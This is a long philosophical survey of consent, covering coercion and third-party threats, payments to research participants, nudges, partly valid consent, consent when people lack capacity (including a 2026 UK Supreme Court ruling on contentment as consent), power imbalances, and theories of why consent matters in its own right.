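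Dougherty also drops Wertheimer's requirement that the person have no reasonable choice but to give in. Suppose Omar tells Ruth that he will pour coffee over her coat unless she lends him a novel. She could put up with a stained coat, but she hands over the book. Omar surely has no right to take it. Dougherty grants that a weak threat is a poor excuse for committing a crime, because we expect people to withstand a lot of pressure before they wrong others. He sees no reason to expect the same of people who are only trying to keep what is theirs.

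The Complaint Principle does not specify which penalties a person may complain about. Dougherty says this requires a separate account of which ways of influencing people are legitimate. The club owner can't complain about losing a customer because she was never entitled to his business, so which penalties a person may complain about still depends largely on what people are entitled to.

Pallikkathayil (2011), in *The Possibility of Choice*, argues instead that coercion takes away the victim's ability to exercise the power of consent. The robber's victim can still think, choose and hand over her purse, but she can't use her authority over her money to settle what he may do, because he will violate another of her rights if she refuses. The patient keeps her authority, because the surgeon will leave her alone if she refuses.

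This explains why a coerced choice can be rational and still not give permission. It also fits the protester, whose refusal would only bring another violation of her rights. But it is hard to apply without a moral baseline. The nightclub customer makes refusal worse for the owner whether he threatens to stop coming or to spread false rumours. To explain why only the false rumours deprive her of her authority, we have to say that he may stop coming but may not slander her. The farmer is a harder case, because if he refused the pinch, the terrorist would respect his refusal and attack other people instead.

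### When someone else makes the threat

Sometimes the threat comes from a third party. In another of Dougherty's examples, a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. The bystander can't stop the bully. The woman asks the bystander to smash the teapot, and it is hard to believe that he wrongs her by doing so. In a companion case, the bully will smash her glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her. The stranger knows that her asking is enough to save the glasses, so he plainly wrongs her if he then pinches her.

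Dougherty deals with these cases by adding an exception to the Complaint Principle. Consent under duress is valid if the person sincerely authorises someone to act for her in circumstances that he can't control. Given what the bully will do, the woman wants the bystander to smash the teapot, but she doesn't want the stranger to pinch her at all. The exception never applies to the person making the threat, because if the victim could direct his actions, she would have him withdraw it.

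In *Consenting Under Coercion*, Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) object that permission doesn't normally depend on the person who gives it wanting anything. Someone who answers a visitor's "May I come in?" with a cold "If you must" has still given him permission to enter. Bajaj and Tomlin think Dougherty has confused the reasons for doing something with permission to do it.

Gerver's *Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (2021) looks instead at how the receiver behaves. On her view, consent is valid if he gives the person every option he owes her and no option he has a duty not to give. The bystander has nothing better to offer, but the stranger could let the woman ask and then leave her alone. Bajaj and Tomlin reply that if the stranger promised to do that, her consent to the pinch would seem to become valid, but only as long as he never acted on it. They compare this to lending a friend a car on Tuesday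 on condition that he doesn't borrow it on Tuesday.

Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive consent and third-party coercion*, argues that people always consent to one thing rather than another. A man who pays a thug threatening to beat him consents to paying rather than being beaten, but the thug already had a duty not to beat him. If he hires a bodyguard instead, he consents to paying rather than going unprotected, and the bodyguard had no duty to protect him for free. This view in effect sets a separate moral baseline for each person who receives consent, which explains how the same threat can invalidate the man's consent to pay the thug but not his consent to pay the bodyguard.

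A receiver may also know nothing about the threat. Dougherty thinks consent is clearly invalid if a physician watches a patient sign the form at gunpoint. He thinks it can still be invalid if the threat came before the patient reached the hospital and the physician doesn't know about it. The physician would then wrong the patient but have an excuse, like someone who harms another person through an unavoidable mistake. Kiener, in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, argues instead that validity depends on the receiver's behaviour and not on the threat on its own, which suggests that an innocent physician has valid consent.

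Whether a threat invalidates consent may depend on what the threat demands. Suppose a man will beat his wife unless she signs a form agreeing to sterilisation. She doesn't want the operation, and a surgeon who performs it does something to her that she never freely permitted, however careful he was. Suppose instead that her husband will beat her unless she has the operation. She may then sincerely want the surgeon to go ahead. By Dougherty's exception, her consent would then be valid, provided the surgeon can do nothing about the threat. A surgeon who knows about the threat can usually do something, such as help her get away from her husband.

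### Large payments to people who need the money

Suppose a clinical trial offers $5,000 to people who earn that much in a year, and one of them says he can't afford to refuse. On Wertheimer's account, he is mistaken if he means that the researchers are coercing him, because refusing would leave him no worse off than before and they don't owe him the money. On Pallikkathayil's account, he keeps his authority over his body, since the researchers will leave him alone if he says no.

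When a poor man agrees to join a paid trial, the validity of his consent might depend only on his options. If so, and if a just society would not have left him so poor, his consent is invalid because he lacks an option he was entitled to. But the same is true when he takes a job or buys medicine, and treating all of his consent as invalid would leave him worse off. It would also be strange if paying him less made the trial more acceptable, though it would make the trial easier to refuse.

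Low payments raise a different worry, that the researchers are exploiting a participant's poverty by getting his help for less than is fair. Dougherty doesn't settle whether exploitative offers invalidate consent, but he suggests first asking whether the person has a complaint about receiving the offer. An underpaid participant could complain that the researchers should have offered more. It doesn't follow that they had no permission to give him the drug, since he may have wanted to take part even on those terms.

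His consent is more doubtful if the researchers are withholding something they owe him. Suppose a hospital has a duty to treat his diabetes but says it will do so only if he joins the trial. By the moral baseline this is a threat, even though it sounds like an offer of free treatment, because refusing would leave him without care he is entitled to. Proposals in some sexual relationships where one person has much more power than the other raise the same question.

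The receiver may also be responsible for the person's lack of alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Zimmerman imagined a destitute man on an island where the only available job pays barely enough to live on. If the employer finds him there, the job is just an offer. If the employer keeps him there by stopping anyone from building boats, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive, because the man would be better off without the employer's interference. The encyclopedia replies that the coercive act seems to be stopping the boats, not offering the job. Either way, the islander has a complaint against this employer that the trial participant may not have against the researchers.

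A large payment could also make someone stop thinking about the risks. His consent would then be doubtful because he didn't understand or couldn't reason about what he was risking. The same payment wouldn't affect the consent of someone who had weighed the risks.

### Nudges

*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* describes a doctor who can tell a patient either that an operation has a 90% survival rate or that it has a 10% mortality rate. The facts are the same, but patients are more likely to agree when they hear about survival. A doctor who picks the wording for that reason is nudging them. She steers their choice without removing an option or penalizing refusal.

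None of the accounts of threats explains what could be wrong with this kind of nudge, because the patient who refuses is no worse off than before and the doctor will respect his refusal. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudged people can still reason well, but sees a separate worry in this, because the nudge's designer can rely on them to guide themselves towards the designer's own ends. Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, thinks that even the best nudges are in tension with autonomy, though he says that this alone doesn't settle which of them are wrong.

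Kiener (2023) proposes that consent is voluntary if and only if the process of obtaining it fits certain principles of justification between the two people. This test could cover both threats and nudges. For example, a doctor might be able to justify mentioning survival first to a terrified patient, but not choosing her wording to fill places in her own study. Dougherty's Facilitative Duty Principle similarly implies that she can't rely on the patient's agreement if he gave it only because she used a misleading frame. She could easily avoid the problem by giving both the survival and mortality figures.

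Doctors can't entirely avoid influencing patients, because they have to choose how to word and order the facts. Patients left to themselves also have biases, such as a tendency to stick with whatever is already happening. In *Choosing how to decide*, Abernethy (2026) suggests letting patients facing serious decisions at the end of life choose how much influence they want. A clinician who knows the patient well would first give the medical facts as neutrally as possible. She would then ask whether he wants her only to inform him, or also to challenge his reasoning, question his values or make a recommendation. He could change his mind at any point.

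Under the proposal, the patient agrees to some influence from the clinician, which is a good answer to the complaint that she interfered with his decision. The proposal works less well for influence that nobody notices. Abernethy says the clinician should present the choice without a default or a recommendation, but the clinician's tone or the order of the questions could still affect how much influence the patient accepts. If every such effect invalidated consent, hardly anyone could consent to medical treatment. A more plausible standard is whether the clinician is trying to help the patient decide by his own values and would be willing to tell him how she is doing it.

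### Can consent be partly valid?

Renzo's idea of defective consent complicates the division between consent that releases someone from a duty and consent that fails to. On his view, the father who silently lets his estranged son take the money fully gives up his claim against him. The son may still have a duty to apologise or make amends, but his father can't demand this as his due, because the remaining duty isn't owed to anyone in particular.

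Renzo supports this by comparing consent with forgiveness. A woman may forgive a man who has never admitted what he did to her. She then has no further claim against him, but he still ought to admit it and apologise. Commands can also be defective. A general whose soldiers are about to charge without orders might hurriedly order the attack to save face. His command is binding, but the soldiers are not following it when they charge.

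Someone who prefers a strict threshold can say that the father's consent is simply valid and that the son should apologise for trying to steal. Renzo replies that the son might have needed the money to prevent a disaster, in which case he did nothing blameworthy but still owes his father an explanation. Keiser's view offers another way to explain this duty without treating the consent as defective. The son risked acting against his father's will, and even a justified risk can call for an explanation, though he would owe it to his father in particular.

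The defect Renzo describes is the receiver's indifference to what the giver wants, not pressure on the giver. He thinks conditional threats do invalidate consent. But his account could extend to milder pressure. If a man pesters a friend for her car until she gives in, she has probably released him from his duty not to take it, but he should still apologise for how he got her to agree.

Bajaj and Tomlin argue that consent given under a severe threat can be partly valid. In their central example, a man will kill a woman unless she has sex with a second man, who overhears the threat and can't stop it. She agrees. They accept that the second man may have sex with her to save her life, but only because she has agreed. They also think that calling the sex "fully consensual" would be a mistake and an insult to her. Her consent weakens his duty not to have sex with her without removing it, and the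 need to save her life can outweigh what is left of that duty. He acts permissibly but still wrongs her, and he should regret that.

If the man had demanded only her agreement, giving it would keep her safe whether or not the sex took place. Her consent would weaken the duty just as much, but the other person would have no good reason to go ahead and would seriously wrong her by doing so. Bajaj and Tomlin can therefore explain the difference without saying that her consent is fully valid in one case and invalid in the other.

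One objection to Bajaj and Tomlin's view is that it deprives her of control. She may want to make it true that the person helping her does her no wrong, and on their view she can't. They reply that she may prefer a view on which he had permission but she was still wronged, and that a strict threshold rules out this combination. Their reply is convincing in their own example, but less so in the teapot case. A woman who sincerely asks a bystander to smash the teapot might be puzzled to hear that he wronged her by doing what she asked.

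The two approaches usually lead to the same practical advice when the person who makes the threat also receives the consent. Bajaj and Tomlin report that Dougherty has proposed treating consent under minor coercion as partly valid, so that acting on it is a less serious wrong than acting without any consent. But acting on it is still wrong, because partly valid consent is never enough by itself to make an act permissible. Omar got the novel by threatening to ruin Ruth's coat, so he should give it back on either view.

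## What is owed to people who cannot give valid consent?

A two-year-old with a broken arm, a man with severe dementia and a woman knocked unconscious in a car crash can't give a doctor permission to treat them, but they still have rights over their bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a surgeon who takes advantage of a patient's anaesthesia to try out an experimental procedure on her. He wrongs her gravely, even though she isn't trying to do anything that he could thwart. A doctor who sets the two-year-old's arm wrongs nobody, although the child didn't consent either, so something other than consent must make that treatment permissible.

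### Three substitutes

When a patient cannot consent, doctors usually rely on an advance directive (her earlier instructions about what should happen to her), a surrogate's judgement of what she would choose, or her best interests. Each fits a different view of why consent matters.

An advance directive comes closest to consent, because the person made the decision herself while she was competent. It fits the view that consent gives people control over their whole lives, including periods when they can no longer make decisions. But people can usually withdraw consent, and someone with dementia may lose both the ability to withdraw a directive and the values behind it. Suppose a woman writes at sixty that she wants no antibiotics if she ever has severe dementia. At eighty she has severe dementia and catches pneumonia, but she enjoys her meals and is fond of the cat. Her doctors should withhold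 antibiotics if consent is about control over a whole life, but the directive has much less authority over her if consent is about living by what one cares about now.

A surrogate, often a relative, asks what the person would choose if she could. This assumes that what matters most is that her life fits her own values, whoever makes the decision. (Whether a choice she never made can permit anything is a separate problem.) This approach can work for the woman in the car crash, whose husband knows what she cares about. But the two-year-old has no settled values to consult, so any guess about what she would choose is really a judgement about what is good for her.

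The best-interests standard treats consent mainly as a way to protect welfare, or at least aims to protect welfare when nobody can consent. In English law, the standard also includes the person's wishes, beliefs and values. Wells (2026), in *Contentment is not consent*, cites a case in which doctors wanted to amputate part of a man's body. He lacked the capacity to decide, but the judge gave more weight to his settled wish and religious convictions than to the medical case for amputation.

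Wells argues that when someone else decides in a patient's best interests, the decision authorises treatment but is not the patient's consent. The law protects the doctor because consent is absent, without treating the patient as having consented. The distinction matters because a parent or court can authorise an operation for someone who can't decide, but nobody can consent to sex on another person's behalf.

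Carers often ask people for permission that they can't validly give. A nurse may ask a man with advanced dementia whether she can wash him, although somebody will have to wash him eventually. Lillehammer suggests that asking can help a child or a recovering patient learn to decide, slow the loss of that ability, or show respect for the person someone used to be. In advanced dementia, asking may no longer improve or preserve the ability to decide, but it can still be a form of consultation, since the nurse can come back later if the man says "not now".

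### Why a refusal can count

The man's "not now" makes a difference, although his "yes" could not have been valid consent. Wells's explanation is that a refusal doesn't exercise a power. The nurse already had a duty not to handle him without permission, and he needs no particular competence to leave that duty in place by refusing.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the unconscious woman hasn't lifted anyone's duty either, and surgeons may operate on her. A nurse needs a much better reason to wash a frightened man who pushes her away than she would if he were unconscious, so his refusal must do more than leave things as they were. She would have to hold him down, which would frighten him and might hurt him, and she would be forcing something on his body against his will, however confused he is.

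A refusal can matter in this way without being decisive. A toddler's screams are a reason to be gentle and quick with a vaccination, and perhaps to try again in ten minutes, but not a reason to leave her unvaccinated. Doctors could likewise override the refusal of the fourteen-year-old with a ruptured appendix.

### A refusal based on a mistake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a competent adult who refuses a safe operation that would prevent a moderate disability, because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. There is no time to convince him of his mistake. For example, he might have a trapped nerve that will leave him with a weak foot for life unless surgeons operate tonight, but refuse because he has confused the operation with one that paralysed his brother.

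There is a serious case for operating anyway. He doesn't prefer a weak foot to surgery, and if he knew the facts he would ask for the operation. In somewhat similar cases, Savulescu has argued that forced treatment goes against a "mere desire" and not a "rational desire". Feinberg, who defended the right to decide foolishly, also thought the state could stop people from harming themselves when their conduct was "substantially nonvoluntary". John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. Mill thought that if there is no time to warn him, others may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

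Current medical practice nevertheless forbids strapping the patient to a bed and operating. One defence of this, which the encyclopedia takes from Enoch, is that autonomy can mean sovereignty, or having the final say over a matter even when uninformed. On this view, the man has the final say over his foot, however mistaken he is about it. The encyclopedia objects that autonomy in this sense can't explain why some matters are his to decide and others are not. The objection is fair, but it hardly weakens the conviction that what happens to his foot is his to decide.

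Mill's example also differs from surgery. The rescuer holds the man for a moment, can let him go once he has heard the warning, and hasn't been told to keep away, whereas the surgeon would cut into someone who has said no. The surgeon also can't rely on the rule that consent requires understanding. Under that rule, a patient's misunderstanding may prevent a yes from lifting the surgeon's duty not to operate, but it doesn't turn a no into permission.

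Patients so often misunderstand important facts that a right to refuse would protect few of them if any such mistake cancelled it. Because only a moderate disability is at stake, the surgeons should leave the patient alone. The answer would be less clear if he were about to die and a single injection would save him.

### Is contentment consent?

The UK Supreme Court recently had to decide whether a disabled person's apparent happiness with confinement can count as consent to it. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects people against arbitrary deprivation of liberty. A deprivation of liberty requires confinement, a lack of valid consent and some state responsibility. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the court held that people were confined if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Everyone in the case assumed that people who lacked the capacity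 to decide about their care could not consent to confinement. Keeping even a happy resident in a foster home therefore required formal authorisation, which the resident had a right to challenge in court.

Wells reports that referrals for authorisation rose from 13,700 in the year before the ruling to 332,455 in 2023–24. Northern Ireland's health minister then proposed guidance under which carers could treat a person as consenting if she showed "a positive attitude to the care arrangements", rather than merely not objecting to them. For example, she might regularly say that she liked where she lived, or seem keen to get home after a trip.

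On 2 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the minister could issue the guidance, and overruled *Cheshire West*. Sales and Simler (2026), giving the court's reasons in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, held that someone who lacks the capacity to decide about her care can still validly consent to confinement if she is aware enough of her living arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. MEG, one of the people in the 2014 case, was generally happy where she lived, and the judges thought this amounted to valid consent, even though staff sometimes restrained her and gave her tranquillisers.

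The judges argued that whether a place feels like a home or a prison is "a basic aspect of human experience", and that a person can judge this without being able to weigh up a care plan. Ignoring her view fails to respect her. It also means professionals must keep assessing whether her home is right for her, which she may find intrusive and upsetting. They added that she has other protections, including her right to private life and her carers' duty to act in her best interests.

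Wells accepts that her feelings should count for a great deal, but denies that they are consent, because consent is something a person does to change what others may do to her. Wells assumes that consent must be communicated, which many philosophers dispute, but the argument doesn't depend on that assumption. Even on the mental-state view, consent requires an intention or a decision, so feeling content is not enough.

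Wells also argues that the resident can love the garden and the staff without knowing that the front door is locked. Even on Millum and Bromwich's minimal view, valid consent would require her to know what she was permitting.

In the court's reply, Sales and Simler distinguish the consent that prevents a deprivation of liberty from the consent needed to waive a right, which must be free and fully informed. They are defining a legal term, and the law can use "consent" more loosely than philosophers do. But a ruling that uses this looser sense doesn't show that the resident has permitted anyone to lock the door. Her carers need some other justification for locking it, such as her safety.

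Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, three charities that took part in the case, argued that finding that a resident consents removes her safeguards against unlawful detention but none of the restrictions on her. Wells adds that the people who confine her also judge whether she is content. Evidence from Mencap described a care provider who thought a man with a learning disability was happy, although he was "regularly breaking objects and hitting his head on hard surfaces". The old safeguards gave his family a hearing, and the family turned out to be right.

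The proposed guidance makes carers responsible for explaining how a resident can be said to consent, and the court was told to expect a formal review at least once a year. The judges said that carers should not infer consent where there is serious doubt. Wells objects that no independent person would check the carers' conclusion. Wells would prefer to keep the safeguards but make reviews lighter and less frequent for people who are clearly settled. That would address much of the court's worry about intrusion without claiming that these residents had consented.

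Wells also thinks the ruling treats disabled people unequally. The European Court of Human Rights has held that competent adults don't lose Article 5's protection just because they gave themselves up to be detained, whereas a disabled resident can now lose it because of how others read her mood. Sales and Simler answer that people who hand themselves in to a prison or police station are in a very different situation from people living in care. Disabled people's organisations don't all share Wells's view. BuDS's *The Supreme Court's Decision About 'Deprivation of Liberty'* criticises the large charities for calling the ruling an attack on disability rights, and says it is too early to tell whether the ruling will help or harm disabled people.

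The judges reached a similar result for people who can't express anything, but for a different reason. They said that a catatonic patient has no physical liberty to exercise, so nobody deprives her of it. Even if this is right about liberty, it doesn't extend to touching her body, because the anaesthetised patient also had no will to override and the surgeon still wronged her.

Lower courts have begun to apply the ruling. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) reports an October decision about a closely supervised 13-year-old boy in Northern Ireland who seemed generally content in his placement. The judge decided the restrictions were too modest to deprive him of his liberty, so he did not rule on consent. He also warned that under the new approach "different judges can and will reach different decisions in very similar cases".

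### When one person can shape the other's answer

An independent assessor could discover that a resident only says she is happy because she is afraid of the staff. It is harder to interpret sincere contentment that the staff have produced. In *Consent across power differentials*, Ramana Kumar asks how anyone can respect the wishes of someone they have a great deal of control over. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each situation. She may sincerely want the child to choose between drawing and going to the park. But if she mentions the park while holding their coats, she already knows what the child will choose. She can influence, perhaps without meaning to, any sign she uses to check that she is respecting the child's wishes.

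Many familiar abuses of consent are selfish, but Kumar thinks a hard problem remains even when the more powerful person acts out of love or strong moral conviction. That power can come from physical force or from having more allies, knowing more, thinking faster, or being better at predicting what the other person will do. In a care home, staff may decide how a resident spends her day and whether she ever sees another place she could live. After five years she may truly like the home, partly because of choices the staff made for her.

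It still matters that she likes it. Other people shape everyone's wishes, and if that alone made agreement worthless, nobody could consent to anything. But the staff can't treat her contentment as independent evidence that they have respected what she wants.

Kumar suggests giving the less powerful person a chance to change her mind and to notice things she couldn't have anticipated when she agreed. For instance, the resident might spend a few weeks in another home and have someone outside both homes to complain to. Kumar also considers reducing the imbalance of power and making decisions jointly, but doesn't claim to know what form joint decisions should take or how unequal people could work that out together. The babysitter can't work it out just by asking the child how they should decide things, because she can influence that answer too.

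## Why might consent matter in its own right?

A surgeon who tries out an experimental procedure on an anaesthetised patient without her consent wrongs her gravely. Suppose the procedure does no damage and leaves no mark, and nobody ever mentions it. She recovers from the operation she did agree to and goes home pleased with her care. Most people would still say the surgeon wronged her, but it is hard to point to anything in her life that went worse because of what he did.

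Philosophers have imagined gentler cases of the same kind. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, quotes one from Arthur Ripstein, who imagines letting himself into your home with burglary keys and napping in your bed. He wears lint-free pyjamas and a hairnet, leaves everything clean, and weighs too little to wear out the mattress. In another, by David Archard, someone swabs the mouth of a person in a deep sleep, who never finds out.

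Anyone who thinks consent matters only because it prevents harm has to explain what is wrong with these acts. Healey (2016), in *The Power of Consent*, doubts that the usual risk of harm fully explains it, since we would still object to an intruder who knew the owner's holiday plans and could be sure of doing no damage. Another possible explanation is that a general rule of asking first protects patients, sustains trust in doctors and deters abuse. But those benefits mostly go to other people on other occasions, and the anaesthetised patient seems to have a complaint of her own.

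### Control over one's life

Most philosophers would say that the surgeon violated her autonomy. DeGrazia and Millum point out that autonomy matters in two ways. Being able to run one's own life is part of living well, though it can conflict with other parts. Someone too keen on independence, for example, may never enjoy a relationship that requires relying on another person. But autonomous people also have a right to make certain decisions, and they keep it even when deciding does them no good. Healey quotes an example from Victor Tadros in which fire has trapped a child in a building. Tadros can save the child only if someone pushes him in on a shopping trolley, past a revolving saw that will cut off his arm. If he asks, the other person is permitted to push him, even though he will end up much worse off.

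Autonomy also seems to explain why people can release others from duties that protect them. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, quotes Seana Shiffrin, who imagines people with complete authority over their bodies and homes but no ability to let anyone else in. In that situation, nobody could permissibly hug a friend or play football. Shiffrin calls it "so impoverished as to be utterly implausible". Renzo similarly thinks Ruth needs the power to consent in order to share her books.

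In his 2016 thesis, Healey agrees that people need some way of allowing others to do what would otherwise wrong them, but asks why it should be consent, when choosing what happens might be enough. He imagines Cassie, who refuses life-saving surgery out of religious conviction while secretly hoping that the doctors will overrule her. Operating would wrong her, even though she wants them to do it. So the value of getting what she wants doesn't explain why the doctors need her permission.

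David Owens raises a deeper puzzle, which goes back to Hume. Suppose a surgeon has a duty not to cut a patient because cutting would hurt her. Her consent doesn't make the cutting hurt any less. If the reason for the duty remains after she consents, it is hard to see how her consent could end the duty. Hume found promising just as mysterious and compared it to transubstantiation, in which a priest's words are supposed to turn bread into the body of Christ.

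The puzzle arises only if each duty is tied directly to an interest that the act would damage. Healey shows that the link could be looser, using T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A homeowner could reasonably reject a principle that let strangers use her bed whenever they liked, because she has an interest in privacy. She is therefore entitled to expect strangers to keep out, and Ripstein wrongs her by coming in even if his nap does her no harm. She could presumably also reject a principle that allowed only harmless naps, since it would open her home to anyone who felt sure his nap would be harmless.

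The same approach helps with Owens's puzzle. In *Permissive consent*, Manson describes the relevant rules as having a built-in exception, so that one person may not do something unless another consents. If nobody could reasonably reject a principle of that kind, the patient's signature meets the exception even if it does nothing to reduce the pain of the operation.

### Does autonomy come down to well-being?

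If people value autonomy only because it makes them better off, an explanation of consent based on autonomy is really about welfare. James Taylor argued in 2004 that it is about welfare. *Understanding the Relationship Between Autonomy and Informed Consent* (White, 2013) sets out Taylor's arguments and replies to them.

Taylor begins by using Shakespeare's *Othello* to examine the duty to inform patients. In the play, Iago controls what Othello does by managing what he hears, so Othello is no longer autonomous. Taylor then imagines a guileless Iago who passes on the same information in good faith. Othello makes the same decision, but nobody is controlling him, and Taylor concludes that he has lost no autonomy. A doctor who carelessly forgets to mention a risk is like the guileless Iago. Her patient is still autonomous, so her duty to mention the risk must have some other basis.

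White replies that a doctor can increase a patient's autonomy by sharing information, even if keeping quiet wouldn't have reduced it. A captain in dangerous waters is in charge of her ship with or without a map, but she can steer better with one. Most of us may have no duty to provide such information, but White argues that doctors do, because patients depend on their knowledge and can't easily get it for themselves.

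Taylor's other argument is about why we inform patients. Information helps people satisfy their desires or act on their values, and Taylor thinks well-being consists in doing so. He concludes that we inform patients for the sake of their well-being, which he thinks strengthens the case for paternalism.

White objects that the argument works only if "values" changes meaning halfway through. If values are just desires, there is more to running one's own life than satisfying them. An ethical vegetarian may wholeheartedly want to eat the meal in front of him, but we should still tell him that it contains meat so that he can act on his principles, even if he wants it just as much afterwards. If values include principles like his, acting on them won't always make him better off, because principles often demand sacrifice. White adds that Taylor's definition of well-being wouldn't support the usual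 kind of paternalism. A forced blood transfusion goes against a Jehovah's Witness's values, so by that definition it can't be for her own good.

This is a good reply if well-being means getting what one wants. It is less effective against a broader view, on which living by one's principles is good for a person even when it leaves her worse off in other ways. DeGrazia and Millum allow that autonomy may be part of well-being. If it is, deciding for herself would be part of what is good for the patient, not just evidence of it, so a doctor couldn't give her the same good by deciding for her.

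Taylor (2024) has since argued, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, that ignorance alone never makes anyone less autonomous. The paper describes Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, learned about raccoons from Disney cartoons, and believes they are a few inches long. When he first sees normal-sized raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monstrous ones. He is mistaken, but he still directed himself to make the call, whatever the facts about raccoons are.

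Taylor thinks consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does. For example, a woman agrees to a lung biopsy, thinking that it involves only a tube down her throat. Her religion forbids intentionally breaking human skin. She directed her own decision, just as Seamus did, but she did not consent to the incision. Taylor concludes that concern for consent, rather than autonomy, justifies informing patients.

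If autonomy means only directing one's own decisions, he may well be right. But people also want autonomy to give them control over what happens to their bodies, and the woman with the biopsy lacks that control. Shiffrin and Renzo have that kind of control in mind, and an innocent mistake can deprive someone of it as effectively as a lie.

### Owning one's body

The idea of control over one's life is too broad to show which matters are one's own to decide. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one doctor examines a man's testicles for cancer without asking, while another looks at a mole on his cheek from across the desk. Neither doctor necessarily interferes with any of his plans, but the testicular examination is a serious violation, while looking at the mole may not require permission. Autonomy also doesn't give a patient the right to the next available donor organ,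 however clearly he has decided that he wants it.

One account of what is ours to decide is that we own ourselves. John Locke wrote that "every Man has a Property in his own Person". An owner can keep people off his land for selfish or foolish reasons, and he needn't prove that a trespasser did any damage. Self-ownership fits the case of the anaesthetised patient well, because the surgeon used something that belonged to the patient. Ripstein holds a related view, inspired by Kant, that what makes harmless touching wrong is the use of another person's body for a purpose she hasn't authorised.

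The encyclopedia objects that owning one's body may mean no more than having the final say over it, which is what needed explaining in the first place. If it means having a definite set of rights, somebody has to show why we have those. Ownership also doesn't explain why it is so much worse to grope someone than to tap them on the shoulder. Nor does it explain why doctors must inform patients, since property rights seldom require anyone to do that. (Forcing doctors to explain things could even violate their ownership of themselves.)

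A defender of the ownership view can say that ownership determines only whose permission we need, and that other principles determine what makes the permission valid. Dougherty's principle about duties to help people decide could explain why a surgeon has to mention the risks. This division is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the boundary of ownership should be drawn around the body.

### Why the body matters so much

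Gerald Dworkin suggested one reason consent might matter in its own right. If his architect ignores him and he dislikes the house, he can move, but "I cannot move from my body". Some writers therefore say that consent protects a person's integrity, her sense of herself as a whole person.

Integrity can explain why some violations are more serious than others. On this view, a violation is more serious the more closely the thing touched is connected to the person. Touching someone's cheek without permission is not as bad as touching a more intimate part of them. Judith Thomson noted that it is worse to touch an unwilling person's body than to touch his shoes, though touching his shoes is a small wrong even when he isn't wearing them.

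In the encyclopedia's example, a magic wand could cure an unwilling patient without cutting her skin, and the question is whether integrity would rule out using it. If integrity means unbroken skin, the wand doesn't seem to violate it, though most people would say that nobody may use the wand on her after she has refused. If integrity means a patient's sense of being whole, the anaesthetised patient never lost it, because she never found out. More plausibly, people have a special claim to decide about their bodies because they have to live in them. Integrity then explains why control over the body matters more than control over other things, but it isn't an alternative to control as an explanation of why consent matters. Integrity also has little to do with Ruth's novels.

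### Being at someone's mercy

Surgeons have great power over patients under anesthesia. Political philosophers call it domination when one person is under another's arbitrary control, even if the other never abuses it. A surgeon who could operate on people without their consent would dominate them in this sense, even if he were kind.

Consent may matter in its own right because it keeps people from being under someone else's control. This would help explain why research participants can withdraw at any time. If they couldn't, signing up would put them under the researchers' control for as long as the study lasted.

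The encyclopedia replies that close monitoring could stop doctors from mistreating patients, and that doctors would still have to ask for consent. That is true, but a patient whose doctor is accountable only to a committee is under the committee's control. Perhaps she escapes arbitrary control only if somebody is accountable to her. Ripstein's nap is harder to explain this way. The napper wrongs the homeowner with a single act, but he doesn't dominate her, because he has no power over her and the police would arrest him if they caught him.

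### An interest in being able to permit

In *The possibility of consent*, Owens (2011) argues that people have an interest in controlling what they and others owe one another, apart from any interest in controlling what happens. He developed the idea in *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, which Healey examines at length. Owens thinks our lives go better if certain acts wrong us unless we consent to them, and he calls this a "permissive interest". A hospital patient has an interest in avoiding pain and in controlling his treatment. On Owens's view, he also has an interest in being able to decide whether the surgeon would wrong him by operating.

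This would solve both problems about control. The nap wrongs the homeowner without harming her because her interest is in such acts being wrong unless she permits them. The patient can lift the duty that comes from his permissive interest by signing, even though the operation will hurt just as much, because that duty never depended on the pain.

Healey thinks appealing to a permissive interest is too easy. Suppose someone claims that a man wrongs a person on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because that person has an interest in his not singing. We would want to know how the singing could make anyone's life worse. Healey also imagines a society that thinks it wrong to look at a certain constellation without your permission. If stargazers look at it in secret, you seem to lose nothing. He therefore calls the permissive interest "a placeholder for the very thing that we seek to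 explain".

Owens answers that nobody can directly prove that knowledge or pleasure is good for us either, and that we can only ask whether assuming so makes sense of how people live. He also suggests that permissive interests may accompany ordinary ones, which would explain why we have them about our bodies but not about constellations. His view has some support. A man who tells a friend to use his car whenever she likes, without caring whether she ever does, seems to want it to be all right for her to take it. But he may want this as a way of being her friend, in which case the permission matters for the sake of the friendship.

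Owens's theory also has some odd consequences. He thinks permissive interests create wrongs only where society recognises those wrongs. This implies that, apart from the harm it does, rape is wrong only because of a social convention, which is very hard to accept. He also thinks that consent and choice lift different duties. A patient who consented to surgery without choosing it could then complain that the surgeon had wronged him, but as Healey says, the patient would be mistaken.

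### Being guided by another person's say

Healey thinks that control doesn't fully explain consent. He criticizes what he calls the "Gate Opener Model", which treats consent mainly as a way for people to control who may enter the areas of life that are theirs.

In his main example, Healey (2022) recalls a time, not long ago, when many people believed that a husband didn't need his wife's consent to have sex with her. Mary, whose husband Ted believes this, acquires the power to put up a protective barrier at will. Ted can now have sex with her only if she lets him. Suppose she also decides whether he would wrong her by doing so, which gives her control over both what happens and what is permissible. Ted still thinks he doesn't need her consent, and only the barrier stops him. Something is badly wrong with their marriage, and giving Mary more control wouldn't fix it.

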